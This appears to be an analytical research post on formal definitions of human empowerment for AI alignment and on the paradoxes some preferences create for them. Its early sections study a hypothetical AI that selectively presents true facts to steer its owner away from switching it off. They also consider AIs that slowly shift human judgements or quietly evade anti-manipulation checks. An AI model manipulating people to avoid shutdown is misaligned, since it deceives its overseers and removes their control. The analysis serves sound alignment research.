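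The argument's weakest step is from "predictable" to "not really her decision". A friend's refusal to take a bribe may be predictable because it comes from her values. Many philosophers hold that free will is compatible with our decisions having causes (*compatibilism*), and another reader raised this objection. On their view, a better model of a woman's mind would make it easier to see which influences had passed through her own reasoning and which had bypassed it. Byrnes could still ask for a definition of "her own reasoning" that excludes the reasoning of someone who has been brainwashed, which compatibilism alone doesn't provide.

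### What happens to channel capacity

Empowerment is still mathematically defined when an AI can predict a person perfectly. An AI that knew for certain which of two buttons its owner would press could still work out what the other button would have done, so the channel capacity doesn't change. Unfortunately, it also doesn't change when the AI manipulates the owner.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to switch off her AI. The switch works, so she can bring about either of two results and her empowerment is 1 bit. She starts undecided, at even odds. Ten facts are relevant to her decision. Five favour leaving the AI on, and each would double the odds that she does so. The other five favour switching it off, and each would halve those odds. Hearing all ten would leave her at even odds. To stay on, the AI truthfully tells her only the five facts in its favour. If she doesn't suspect that it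 chose them selectively, the odds rise to 32 to 1, and she is 97% likely to leave it on.

The manipulation leaves her empowerment, measured as channel capacity, at 1 bit. Her attainment power is also still 1 bit, because she could get either result if she tried. Effective empowerment, which depends on what she is likely to do, falls from 1 bit to 0.20. But it would fall just as far if the facts really did favour the AI by 32 to 1 and the AI had honestly told her all of them, so it can't be used to tell manipulation from good advice.

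Byrnes is therefore attacking the everyday concept of empowerment and the claim that some formula captures it. He had already said, in a comment under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, that he has a concept of empowerment but no idea how somebody would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. We can define the turtle's empowerment as a channel capacity and get a number, but it is hard to know whether a larger number would be any better for the turtle.

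In the same comment, Byrnes described an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for a man, and another that spends Monday brainwashing him into wanting more power. Either way, the man has more resources from Tuesday onwards, and Byrnes couldn't see how the formula would distinguish between the two. Cannell answered that a very capable AI could get the resources more efficiently by itself. That makes the brainwashing less likely, but only because it is less efficient.

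### Steering a decision with true facts

One reader replied to Byrnes that wanting something doesn't require an uncaused will. In control theory, a system *controls for* a quantity if it acts to bring that quantity closer to a target, as a thermostat does with temperature. An engineer can test for this by changing the circumstances. If the woman had started out more doubtful about the switch and the AI had responded by finding more facts in favour of it, the engineer could conclude that the AI was controlling for her decision.

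This test works without any notion of free will, and it correctly detects that the AI is steering her. But a tutor who tries one explanation after another until a pupil understands is also controlling for what the pupil ends up believing. Byrnes wants AI systems to do this, because he thinks their most important use will be to discover difficult truths and explain them to people. He therefore rejects designs that make an AI indifferent to what people end up wanting. Control theory can detect steering, but a further standard is needed to distinguish the tutor from the manipulator.

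Byrnes accepts that a muddled everyday concept can have a precise counterpart that keeps much of its meaning. Temperature is a useful concept even though an observer who could track every particle wouldn't need it. Abram Demski has suggested that agency might be similar. He defines a *Vingean agent* as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions, like a chess grandmaster who will surely beat a beginner with moves the beginner can't foresee. This might be a good definition of an agent, but it doesn't help with manipulation, because a man whom an AI had brainwashed into loving paperclips would still be a Vingean agent if he devised clever plans for making more of them. The woman would still be one too, even if she devised clever plans to stop anyone from turning off her AI.

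Another reader argued that a precise definition of non-manipulation probably exists, even though nobody has found it. On this view, a general intelligence works by splitting problems into smaller ones and giving each to a different part of itself. If one part could take over the others for its own purposes, the whole mind would stop working, so any such mind must already have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another.

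Byrnes doubts that brains have separate parts of this kind. Someone drying a wool sweater for an evening out doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer, because they keep the evening in mind. The reader pointed out that people often lose sight of the larger goal. Even if the reader is right about minds, the solution might not carry over to the woman. Interference with a part of a mind is easy to recognise because the part gets its goal from the larger plan. No larger plan determines whether she should want her AI on.

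Another proposal defines manipulation in terms of beliefs instead of free will. The manipulator conveys falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give someone false beliefs, and the person then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the manipulator. The definition has to include partial truths because the AI never lied. It correctly counts the AI's behavior as manipulation, since the woman thinks the evidence is 32 to 1 when it is even.

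But suppose that false rumours had already turned her against the AI, so that she started at odds of 1 to 32. The same five facts, chosen for the same selfish reason, would bring her to even odds, which is where the full evidence would put her. The AI would have steered her to its own advantage and made her beliefs more accurate. A reader made the general point that if someone starts out wrong, a manipulator can steer them while only correcting their mistakes. The definition also fails if the facts change what she cares about, because she then has no false belief to correct. Harms worried that harrowing stories about pigs might have this effect.

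The same reader suggested asking how far the result depends on the person. A manipulative AI will bring everyone to the same conclusion whatever they value, while the result of good advice varies with the person. This test gives the right answer whether the woman starts undecided or misled, provided the AI would have pushed anyone towards leaving it on. The test also makes the AI's reasons matter more than its words. Telling someone to play a faulty slot machine is advice if the speaker expects them to win and manipulation if the speaker knows they'll run out of money first. But a teacher with a sound proof also brings everyone to the same conclusion. The reader saw this difficulty and suggested that the test might need to consider the course of the conversation as well as its result.

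### Leaving the line to human judgement

Several readers thought Byrnes was asking for too much precision. One proposed that an owner tell their AI not to do anything the owner would consider manipulation, and to report doubtful cases. In the switch example, the AI would have to admit that it had chosen the five facts in its own favour, and the woman could then ask for the other five. This instruction solves the problem better than any formal definition, as long as the AI is honest and puts obeying it ahead of staying switched on.

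Another reader doubted that the second condition would hold. Suppose an AI strongly wants a world full of pink ponies. It could make sure that its owner never asks the awkward question, or that somebody else asks it instead. It could also change the owner's views through steps that each seem acceptable at the time. The owner would see no manipulation in hindsight, but would have been horrified to hear the whole plan at the start. The first reader replied that an AI that truly wanted to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to avoid manipulating anyone, and wouldn't look for ways around its own test. They disagree mostly about whether developers can build an AI with that priority.

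Consent might help with some cases. People agree to therapy and coaching knowing that these may change them, and one reader thought their consent turns manipulation into guidance. Another reader noted that a fair number of these people later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them.

A reader proposed a more careful version of the idea, in which a change of mind is *legitimate* if the person would now trust the opinion they'd have after going through the process that changes it, and *illegitimate* if they wouldn't. Most people refuse heroin even though they know they'd want more once they had tried it. The woman would presumably trust the opinion she'd form after hearing all ten facts, but not the one she'd form after hearing five that the AI had picked. This test gives the right answer for the switch, but it leaves the standard of trust to the woman, and the reader expects any full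 account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" is a more helpful word than "not manipulative", but he doesn't think it provides the precise definition he wanted.

He also considers using human judgement in general instead of a definition, but his original worry still applies, because an AI that learns what is acceptable from people's judgements can slowly change those judgements. He expects people who work on language models to see human judgement as the obvious solution, and he declines to comment on whether it would work for those models. His pessimism is therefore about a kind of AI that nobody has yet built, and it needn't apply to systems that learn from large amounts of human writing and feedback.

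### An AI's grasp of its own empowerment

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* suggests another way for an AI to acquire the concept. Cannell argues that a mind learns most of what it knows about minds from itself, so it will use its model of itself as a template for everyone else. Chess players predict an opponent's moves by considering what they would do, although poker players need a more individual model of each opponent. But Cannell thinks individual differences matter little for long-term planning, so an AI that understood its own empowerment could apply much of that understanding to people.

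Byrnes took this to mean that an AI would first learn what it means to avoid being manipulated, and then extend the same protection to people. He doubts that this would work. An AI that wants paperclips will resist any attempt to change that desire simply because the change would lead it to make fewer paperclips. Its goal is fixed, whereas people are still working out what they want in the long run, and when they object to manipulation they are partly expressing a view about how that process should go. The paperclip AI has never had to work out what it wants, so protecting its own goal would not teach it how to protect people from manipulation.

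In the switch example, how much the AI could learn from its own case depends on whether the five facts changed the woman's plans or her values. If her values are settled and the facts changed only her plans, the AI can understand the harm, because selective information would make its own plans worse too. If she is still working out how much she values having the AI around, the AI can't learn how it should talk to her from its own experience of guarding a fixed goal.

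Cannell replied that Byrnes had misread him, and that the quoted passage was about technical problems in defining an agent's actions, not manipulation. He expects capable AI systems to understand their own empowerment, but thinks an AI motivated only by its own empowerment would be dangerous. He also said that empowering people is not the same as never manipulating them. Manipulation might sometimes be the best way to increase someone's long-term potential, as parents sometimes find with their children, and he thinks every approach to AI safety has to deal with this trade-off. If leaving the AI on would increase the woman's influence over her future, an AI built to Cannell's plan would need some other reason to tell her the five facts it had left out.

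## Preferences that leave the measure without a value

Attainment power and value-based power depend on what people want, so they can be left without a value when people have unusual preferences. Someone may have only unattainable goals, no preferences at all, preferences that run in a circle, a goal about their own power, a desire for whatever the AI chooses, or concern for a person who cares about them in return. Empowerment has a value in all six cases because channel capacity doesn't depend on what anyone wants, though it can be infinite for other reasons, such as a lack of noise. Philosophers and economists have studied several of these preferences as problems for theories of welfare. There seems to be little published work on how they affect measures of power, so most of the calculations here follow directly from the definitions.

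### When no goal on the list is attainable

Attainment power is log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, where C(s, g) is the person's chance of attaining each goal g on the list. Suppose the list for the man in the hallway contains only the four rooms, and all four doors are permanently locked. Every C is 0, so the sum is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. His empowerment is 0 bits, and his value-based power is also 0 because nothing depends on what he does.

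Giving a hopeless state a power of minus infinity can leave Heitzig and Potham's robot unable to choose an action. The robot gives each action a weight that depends on the power people will have later. An action with any chance of leading to such a state, however small, has a weight of 0. If every action has some such chance, all the weights are 0, and the robot would have to divide 0 by 0 to work out how often to take each action.

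Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state satisfy at least one goal prevents this, because the man then always has a goal he has already attained, and his power can't fall below 0 bits. They call the requirement crucial, and their rule that power adds up across unrelated situations shows why. If the sums for two unrelated situations are X and Y, the sum for both together is XY, so the function F that turns sums into power must satisfy

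F(XY) = F(X) + F(Y)

If Y could be 0, this would become F(0) = F(X) + F(0). As long as F(0) is finite, F(X) must then be 0 for every X, so everybody would have the same power.

The requirement applies to every state, including one in which the man is dead, so some goal on his list has to count as attained even then. It also undermines Heitzig and Potham's argument that ζ = 2 makes the scale symmetrical, because no score can be negative if the person's starting state also satisfies a goal. For a person whose outcome is pure chance among four possibilities, with no discounting, the sum is 1 + 4 × (1/4)² = 1.25, which gives a score of 0.32 bits instead of −2.

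Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement, because a goal that already holds at the start would let their onlooker guess the goal before anyone had acted. They accept that attainment power can fall to minus infinity, because the lower bound they derive from it never goes below zero. This bound is enough for their inequality, but it doesn't help a robot that maximises attainment power directly.

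### Total indifference

If Alice doesn't care what she has for dinner, her local power in Harms's formula is 0. The measure still has a value, but an AI can't use it to tell whether she has obedient servants or is locked in a cell with nothing to eat but broccoli.

Her empowerment still differs between these situations, and so does her attainment power if the list contains the three dishes. Harms's averaged measure differs too, but only because it doesn't take her indifference into account.

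A more serious failure occurs if a designer first rescales everyone's scores to a common range. There is a good reason to do this, since otherwise somebody who hands out scores in the thousands would count for more than somebody who hands out scores in single figures. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, defend a rule for group decisions that begins by putting each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual formula is

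rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

For someone with no preferences, the highest and lowest scores are equal, and every rescaled score is 0/0.

As preferences get weaker, the formula doesn't approach any single value that could be used for someone who is indifferent. Suppose Alice likes pizza a thousandth of a point more than the other dishes. After rescaling, pizza gets 1 and the others get 0, exactly as if she adored pizza. If she likes cake a thousandth of a point more instead, cake gets 1 and the others get 0. This happens however small the difference is, so the designer has to make up a rule for indifferent people, such as giving them 0 for everything.

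Rescaling also inflates very weak preferences. If the servants are obedient and Alice orders her favourite 90% of the time, a preference of a thousandth of a point gives her a local power of 0.00057 on the original scale. After rescaling, she gets 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, as much as someone who cares intensely. Harms gives everyone the same limits, −100 and 100, but doesn't stretch each person's scores to reach them, so his formula never produces 0/0. He points out that stretching would treat dinner as though it were everything Alice cared about.

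### Circles and gaps

Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. An assistant that always offered her something she preferred to the drink in her hand would never finish. There is no best attainable drink, and no way to write her preferences as scores, because the scores would have to satisfy

v(tea) > v(coffee) > v(juice) > v(tea)

and no number is greater than itself. Value-based power needs such scores, so it is undefined for her. A designer could break the circle by deleting one of her three preferences, but each deletion gives her a different favourite. Treating all three drinks as equal would avoid choosing a favourite, but it would also reduce her local power to 0.

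Attainment power still has a value because it is calculated one goal at a time. The robot estimates how likely she would be to get tea if she tried, and never has to compare tea with juice. If all three drinks are available, those goals on their own give log₂ 3 bits. If someone added the goal "have the best drink", no state would satisfy it. Heitzig and Potham allow such goals, which add nothing to the sum.

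Gaps in a person's preferences cause a different problem. Suppose a woman can't rank being a judge against being a cellist, though she prefers either to being a clerk. She isn't indifferent between the two, because a slightly higher salary for the judge wouldn't make her prefer that job. A common way to represent her preferences is with several sets of scores, each filling the gap differently. One set might give judge 100, cellist 20 and clerk 0, while another swaps the first two numbers.

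Her AI can coach her in law or in music. An application in the field it coaches always succeeds, while an application in the other field succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves her a clerk. Assume that people apply for the career they most want, and that random values favour each career equally often. Her local power is then:

| Help from the AI | Scores with judge first | Scores with cellist first |
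|---|---|---|
| Coaching in law | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| Coaching in music | 26.7 | 63.3 |

Both sets of scores fit her preferences, but they rank the two kinds of help in opposite orders. Her value-based power therefore has no single value, and an AI that used only one column would be making her career decision for her. Empowerment and attainment power each give the two kinds of coaching equal scores, which is consistent but doesn't help the AI choose between them.

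### A goal about one's own power

People also have wishes about power itself. A monk might want very little of it, and a patient might want to regain control over her life. If the list of goals includes such a wish, attainment power has to be computed from a list that refers to attainment power.

In a final state, nothing more happens, so each goal either holds (C = 1) or doesn't (C = 0). The monk in this state has attained one ordinary goal, and his list also contains the goal "my power is below half a bit".

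- If this goal holds, he has attained two goals, and his power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. That is more than half a bit, so the goal doesn't hold.
- If it doesn't hold, he has attained one goal, and his power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. That is less than half a bit, so the goal holds.

No value is consistent, whatever ζ is. However, the trouble arises only when the monk has attained exactly one ordinary goal:

| Ordinary goals attained | Power if the extra goal holds | Power if it doesn't | Result |
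|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | minus infinity | It holds |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | Contradiction |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | It doesn't hold |

The patient's wish causes the opposite problem. Suppose she has attained one ordinary goal and also wants a power of at least half a bit. Her power is 1 bit if this wish counts as fulfilled and 0 bits if it doesn't, so both values are consistent. The definition doesn't determine which is right. An AI that scored itself on her power could assume the higher value.

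A close published match in the philosophy of well-being is *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* (2023), which concerns theories on which a person's attitudes determine how well their life goes. It builds on an older example by Bradley, in which Epimenides has a desire of strength 5 for an apple and a desire of strength 10 that his life go badly. He doesn't get the apple. If the second desire is satisfied, his life totals −5 + 10 = 5, so his life goes well and the desire isn't satisfied. If the second desire isn't satisfied, his life totals −5 − 10 = −15, so his life goes badly and the desire is satisfied.

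Some theories avoid Bradley's paradox by counting only coherent judgements about what is good for a person, which rules out judging that something is good for you because it is bad for you. *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* therefore describes Pythagoras, who dislikes the number ten. Nine of his judgements have been satisfied, and he also judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten were. If that judgement is satisfied, it is the tenth, so it isn't satisfied. If it isn't satisfied, only nine are, so it is. In terms of attainment power, nine attained goals give 3.17 bits and ten give 3.32, so Pythagoras is like someone who wants a power below 3.2 bits.

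Pythagoras's judgement is harder to dismiss than Epimenides's desire because it isn't incoherent in itself. If only eight of the others had been satisfied, it would have been satisfied without a paradox. *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* compares him to someone who wants two cakes and can afford only one. A theory could exclude the judgement whenever it leads to a paradox, but Pythagoras could reasonably reply that he really does value avoiding ten and has been unlucky. It could also exclude every judgement that might lead to a paradox, but that would rule out his even in the harmless case with eight.

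Heitzig and Potham exclude the monk's wish to have little power, because the designer fixes each goal as a set of states before the robot computes anyone's power. The monk can have the goal of owning no more than a bowl and a robe, but not the goal of keeping his power below half a bit, because his power in a given state depends partly on how the robot will behave, and the robot hasn't yet chosen its policy.

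This blocks the contradiction but loses much of what people mean by autonomy. A designer can list "she has a key to the front door" or "a gauge in her room shows at least half a bit", but she might have the key and still be unable to go anywhere, and the gauge might be wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow goals about a whole course of events, such as never entering a certain room. That covers more wishes, but a course of events includes only what happened, and autonomy also depends on what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

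A standard remedy from logic would let the measure handle some of these wishes. The robot first computes power from ordinary goals alone, with its policy held fixed, and then allows extra goals that refer only to this first figure. If the monk attains one ordinary goal, his first figure is 0 bits, which fulfils his wish for less than half a bit of ordinary power. Counting that wish as well brings his total to 1 bit, which causes no contradiction because the wish was only about ordinary power. The remedy doesn't help a monk who wants little power of any kind, including the power to fulfil this wish.

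Another option is to let goals be partly attained. *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (2009) uses this idea against the original paradox, by allowing how close a desire is to being satisfied to count. Suppose the monk's wish is fully met at 0 bits, not met at all at 1 bit, and met in proportion in between. If x is the degree to which it is met and ζ = 2, then

x = 1 − log₂ (1 + x²)

The solution is x ≈ 0.58, which gives the monk a power of 0.42 bits. A solution always exists if the degree changes without jumps. But the figure depends on the curve the designer picks, and the curve changes a wish for less than half a bit into a wish for as little as possible.

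A designer could also accept that there is more than one answer and report them all. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, develops this approach for forecasts that affect what they predict. In his example, a founder asks an AI how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Announcing 10% would make 10% come true, and the same goes for 80% and 90%. Heitzig worries that an AI free to choose among such answers could use its choice to steer events. His rule removes the choice:

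1. Start with what would happen if the AI gave no answer.
2. Add whatever would happen if it announced any part of the set so far.
3. Repeat until nothing new appears, adding any value that the results approach without reaching.

Heitzig doesn't apply this to power, but the same steps work for the monk. Starting from either value leads to the other, so the answer is the set containing 0 bits and 1 bit. This set accurately represents the contradiction, but it doesn't give a robot the single number it needs to compare two states.

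### Wanting whatever the AI chooses

Suppose Alice sincerely wants whatever her servants decide to serve, whether that is pizza or broccoli. An AI that tried to satisfy her would succeed with any dinner, so it couldn't use her preferences to choose one.

If she scores whatever the AI serves at 100, both averages in Harms's formula are 100, so their difference disappears and value-based power is 0 under every policy. Attainment power also stays defined if the list includes the goal "I get what the AI chose", but the AI attains this goal for her automatically. If it is the only goal on the list, her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits whatever the AI does. If there are other goals, it adds 1 to the sum in every state. This never changes which of two states ranks higher, but it brings their scores closer together. Without it, the scores for one and two attainable goals differ by 1 bit, and with it they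 differ by 0.585 bits. A robot that chooses at random in proportion to such scores would then have a weaker preference for giving her the second goal.

Fixing the goals in advance also excludes Alice's wish, because the states that fulfil it change with the AI's policy. Her empowerment depends only on whether the servants would bring her anything she might order, not on the wish.

There seems to be no published treatment of pure deference for these measures, but it has the same structure as the founder's question, because every answer becomes true once the AI gives it. Heitzig's rule would start with the dish Alice would want if the servants said nothing. Announcing that dish wouldn't change her mind, so the rule would return it as the only answer. He also describes a more even-handed version that includes every answer that would make itself true. This version would return all three dishes,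 which leaves the AI without a definite instruction. The single answer also requires Alice to have some preference when nobody guides her, and someone who defers completely may not have one.

Most people who say "you choose" don't defer in this way. They want a good dinner, expect the other person to know what they would enjoy, and would complain about rotten fish. All three measures can handle that preference. The problem case would matter more if an AI could cause it, because a person persuaded to want whatever the AI does is very easy to satisfy.

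### Two people who care about each other

Ana and Ben each have a private well-being, u₁ and u₂, which covers everything except their feelings about each other. Each also cares about the other's total well-being, with weights a and b:

U₁ = u₁ + aU₂

U₂ = u₂ + bU₁

Ana's total depends on Ben's, which depends on Ana's. Substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = u₁ + au₂ + abU₁, and therefore

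U₁ = (u₁ + au₂) / (1 − ab)

Suppose both have a private well-being of 3. The table shows each person's total at three levels of affection, and what happens to it if both private figures rise to 4:

| Weight on the other person (a = b) | Total when u₁ = u₂ = 3 | Total when u₁ = u₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | No solution | No solution |
| 2 | −3 | −4 |

When both weights are 0.5, Ana's total converges to 6. She starts at 3, and adding half of Ben's 3 gives her 4.5. Adding half of his new total to her original 3 gives 5.25, then 5.63, and so on. When both weights are 1, the equations require U₁ = 6 + U₁, which is impossible. With the same weights, if Ana's private figure were 3 and Ben's were −3, the two equations would be equivalent and have infinitely many solutions. So when ab = 1, the equations have either no solution or infinitely many.

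The result for a weight of 2 is defined but misleading. Ana and Ben have good lives and love each other very much, yet each has a total of −3, and making both lives better lowers it to −4. An AI that maximized these totals would try to make them miserable. Although −3 correctly solves the equations, it no longer describes what happens when each person takes pleasure in the other's happiness. Repeated substitution gives 3, 9, 21, 45 and keeps growing, so it never reaches −3.

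Economists have long studied these systems. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) asks when the goods each person receives uniquely determine the utilities of people who care about one another's utility. He shows that well-behaved systems correspond to matrices with a *dominant diagonal*. For Ana and Ben, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and −a and −b elsewhere. In the standard definition, the diagonal is dominant if, in some choice of units for each person's utility, every diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the other entries in its row, ignoring signs.

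For two people, the condition is ab < 1. One of them can therefore care more about the other than about themselves, as long as the other person's coefficient is low enough to keep ab below 1. If a = 2 and b = 0.4, Ana's total is 45 and Ben's is 21, and both totals rise when either life improves.

The larger the group, the less weight its members can give one another before the condition fails. If each of n people gives the same weight a to everyone else, the condition is a(n − 1) < 1. With a weight of 0.05 and private figures of 3, each member of a group of 11 has a total of 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. In a group of 21, the same weight gives 3/0, so there is no solution. Bergstrom extends the theory to infinitely many people to analyse endless generations that care about one another. For example, if everyone gives a weight of 0.3 to their parents' generation and 0.3 to their children's, and every private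 figure is 3, a total of 7.5 for each generation fits all the equations.

Value-based power depends on these results because it needs a score for every outcome. At a weight of 0.5, Ana's score is 1.33u₁ + 0.67u₂, which an AI can use like any other set of values. At a weight of 1, she generally has no score, so the measure is undefined. At a weight of 2, her score is reversed, so better outcomes get lower scores.

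Attainment power avoids the problem if the goals are fixed sets of states, such as those in which Ben has a job. It fails if goals can refer to each other. Suppose Ana's only goal is that Ben attains his goal, and Ben's only goal is that Ana attains hers. Both could succeed or both could fail without contradiction, so neither person's power has a single value.

A designer can remove the loop by letting each person care only about the other's private well-being, so that U₁ = u₁ + au₂. This formula always has a value, and with a weight of 2 it gives Ana 9 instead of −3. But it leaves out part of what Ana feels, because she no longer gains anything from the happiness Ben takes in hers.

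## People who want fewer options

A woman who spends her savings, goes to bed or takes a vow has less empowerment afterwards, at least for a while. Empowerment is defined both before and after, but an AI that maximises it has a reason to oppose her choice. Several readers of Cannell's essay raised cases like these, and he replied to most of them.

A reply might show only that the AI would allow a person to choose fewer options. If the AI's objective still scores that choice as a loss, the AI has a reason to make it less likely. A very capable AI would probably find ways to do that without forbidding anything.

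### Spending and sleeping

One reader objected that an AI maximising a person's power would oppose the person ever using that power, because using power often means spending it. Cannell answered that most spending converts one kind of influence into another. Money spent on an evening with friends brings social standing, and a trip in a submarine brings knowledge and a good story. This answer works if the AI's measure of power counts friendship and knowledge at roughly their real worth. He accepted that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a real loss of power.

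Suppose a woman's savings give her 1,024 possible courses of action next year, or 10 bits, and such a meal would reduce them to 512, or 9 bits. Cannell suggests matching the AI's discount rate to hers, so that the AI would trade some later options for more now. If she gives next year half the weight of today, the loss shrinks from 1 bit to half a bit. Discounting never turns the loss into a gain, because the score doesn't count the meal itself. A short-sighted AI would favor keeping restaurants within her reach tonight, but ordering would still lower the score.

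A horizon that ended before next year would remove the loss. But another reader pointed out that any fixed cut-off gives odd results for choices whose effects fall just before or just after it, and that an adaptive cut-off would be hard to build.

Cannell's other suggestion, learning short-term wants directly, does work for the meal. If the AI gives her enjoyment more weight than the lost options, the meal counts as a gain, but someone still has to decide how many bits of empowerment that enjoyment is worth.

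The AI has to look further ahead to see the benefit of sleep. Suppose a man can choose among four activities in each waking hour, and each choice leaves a distinct trace, so every hour is worth 2 bits. Over the next eight hours, staying up gives him 16 bits and sleeping gives him none. Over 24 hours, sleeping for the first eight gives him 32 bits, while staying up gives him 24 if exhaustion reduces each of the last 16 hours to half a bit. An AI that looks a day ahead therefore favors sleep, though it would still count sleeping late on Sunday as a loss if he didn't need the rest. Shortening the horizon would make the AI more likely to permit the dinner, but also less likely to permit sleep.

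### Committing to one course

People also want to settle on something and accept the consequences. A reader gave the examples of tourists who go deep under the sea in a submarine and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. The copilot in *AvE* showed a small version of the same problem when it hovered instead of landing.

Many commitments give people more influence than they take away. Someone who signs a mortgage gets a house, and someone who keeps promises gets offers that nobody would make to an unreliable person. An AI with a good enough model of society would count these as gains. But a monk who gives up property at 25 may want only a simpler life in return.

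Cannell's argument relies on long-term wants agreeing with empowerment. The monk wants fewer options for the rest of his life, so modelling short-term wants separately doesn't cover his case.

The reader who raised these cases considered an AI with two modes, one that widens the person's options and one that infers the person's goal and helps with it. A separate part of the system would detect when the person means to commit and switch modes. The reader was right to doubt this idea, because an AI in the first mode has an incentive to keep the person from committing, and the second mode is the goal inference that empowerment was supposed to replace.

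### Binding oneself

Suppose a gambler asks his AI to block every betting site for a year. An AI maximising his empowerment would refuse, even though he would lose his savings if he relapsed, and with them most of his other options. Empowerment is measured as channel capacity, which is calculated for the best possible use of the available actions, and that can include never visiting a betting site. Removing an action therefore can't raise capacity, however likely the man is to misuse it.

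Attainment power can give a different answer, because it includes a model of the person's mistakes. Suppose the list contains three goals, which are to pay for a course, go on a trip and place a bet. With the sites open, the man can always bet, but when he tries for the course or the trip he sometimes relapses and loses the money. With the sites blocked, he gets the course or the trip for certain and can't bet. With no discounting and ζ = 2, the values are:

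| | Empowerment if he makes no mistakes | Attainment power, 40% relapse | Attainment power, 10% relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites open | 1.58 bits | 0.78 bits | 1.39 bits |
| Sites blocked | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A robot maximising attainment power would block the sites if the chance of a relapse were above about 29%, whether or not the man asked it to. Blocking them is sensible for the man with a 40% chance, but the robot would refuse to do it for the man with a 10% chance, even if he begged.

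An AI trained to obey its principal would block the sites when asked. But if it gave most weight to the principal's present instructions, as Harms recommends, it would also unblock them when the man asked it to at two in the morning.

### Ending one's life

One reader imagined living well for 500 years, deciding that this was enough, and wanting to die. Cannell agreed that an AI devoted only to that person's empowerment would never favor their giving up, but said it might by then have given them so much power that it could no longer stop them. He thought an AI serving all of humanity might accept some such deaths, because humanity's total empowerment would hardly change. In both cases, the death still counts as a loss under the AI's objective.

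The first reply also assumes that the AI would give people this choice. Assisted dying is legal in several countries. Suppose a terminally ill patient has 1,000 possible futures, and the AI managing her care could add assisted dying as another. The extra option raises her empowerment by log₂(1,001/1,000), or about 0.0014 bits. If she takes it, her empowerment falls from about 10 bits to 0. An AI that maximized the sum of her empowerment before and after the decision would offer the option only if it estimated her chance of taking it at less than about one in 7,000.

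The reader who imagined the 500 years said that if people have to overpower the AI or bargain with it to get something they might validly want, the design depends on corrigibility, which Cannell had said it wouldn't need. Cannell replied that there would be nothing to negotiate, because the AI would aim to give people more choice. This reply holds for most choices, but not for the patient's.

Cannell also defends the result itself. He imagines Bob, a contented man who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray causes a benign tumour in his brain. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted the AI to prevent this, and even with it he would probably accept a cure. Cannell thinks suicidal wishes come from suffering, and nearly everyone who has them would prefer to lose the suffering and live. He expects any fully successful AI design to prevent suicide, so he counts the result in favour of empowerment.

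This is a good argument for treating Bob, but it depends on what Bob wanted before and what he would accept now, and empowerment doesn't account for either. Empowerment gives the same answer for a patient who has no prospect of a cure and has held the same view of her own death for decades. Elsewhere in the discussion, Cannell concedes that his convergence argument doesn't hold for people who want to die.

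### Measuring freedom without preferences

Economists had already debated whether more options are always worth more. Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that, in standard theory, a consumer who loses every option except the best one is exactly as well off as before. That is reasonable if options are only a means to an end. Sen thought they might also matter in themselves, and he distinguished the amount of freedom a person has from its contribution to their well-being. On this view, the gambler can have less freedom and a better life. Designing an AI to maximise people's freedom for their own good assumes that more freedom always increases well-being.

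To compare amounts of freedom without knowing anyone's preferences, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) ranked *menus*, which are sets of options from which a person picks one. They proposed three axioms:

1. All menus with a single option give the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option they share, doesn't change which menu ranks higher.

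Under these three axioms, menus can only be ranked by how many options they contain. By the first axiom, tea alone ties with coffee alone. Add juice to both, and by the third axiom {tea, juice} ties with {coffee, juice}. Juice alone also ties with water alone, so adding coffee to both makes {coffee, juice} tie with {coffee, water}. Therefore {tea, juice} ties with {coffee, water}, and the same steps show that any two menus of equal size tie. By the second axiom, {tea, coffee} beats {tea}, and adding juice to both shows that {tea, coffee, juice} beats {tea, juice}. A menu with one more option therefore always ranks higher, whatever the options are. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called simple counting a "naive principle".

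Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms and found that the first one keeps the quality of the options out of the ranking. If the second axiom allows an extra option to leave freedom unchanged, the only alternative to counting is a ranking in which all menus tie. If the third axiom also covers only adding options, and not removing them, more options may stop making a difference once a menu reaches a certain size.

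Capping the number of options the AI counts would suit some of these people. With a cap of 500, the AI wouldn't oppose the woman buying her dinner, because she would still have 512 courses of action. It would still oppose the monk if he wanted to go below 500.

Sen's best-known objection to measuring freedom by counting options is that three terrible options would give a person as much freedom as three wonderful ones. The man in the hallway would gain 0.32 bits of empowerment from a fifth door whether it led to a garden or to a room on fire. Sen's capability approach counts only what people value and have reason to value, which requires some judgement about what is valuable.

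David Kreps had given a different reason for wanting options in 1979, which is that people don't know what they will want later. If a person might turn out to have any of several tastes k, with probability p(k), the value of a menu A is

V(A) = Σ p(k) × max over x in A of uₖ(x)

where uₖ(x) is how much they would like option x if they had taste k. Suppose a woman is booking a restaurant for Friday and is equally likely to want fish or steak. The dish she wants will be worth 10 to her, and the other will be worth 4. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 7 on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. If she already knew that she would want fish, both restaurants would be worth 10. A disgusting third dish would add nothing, because she would never order it.

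Each of these approaches has a close relative among the measures for AI:

| Approach | What counts | Closest AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pattanaik and Xu | The number of options | Empowerment when chance plays no part |
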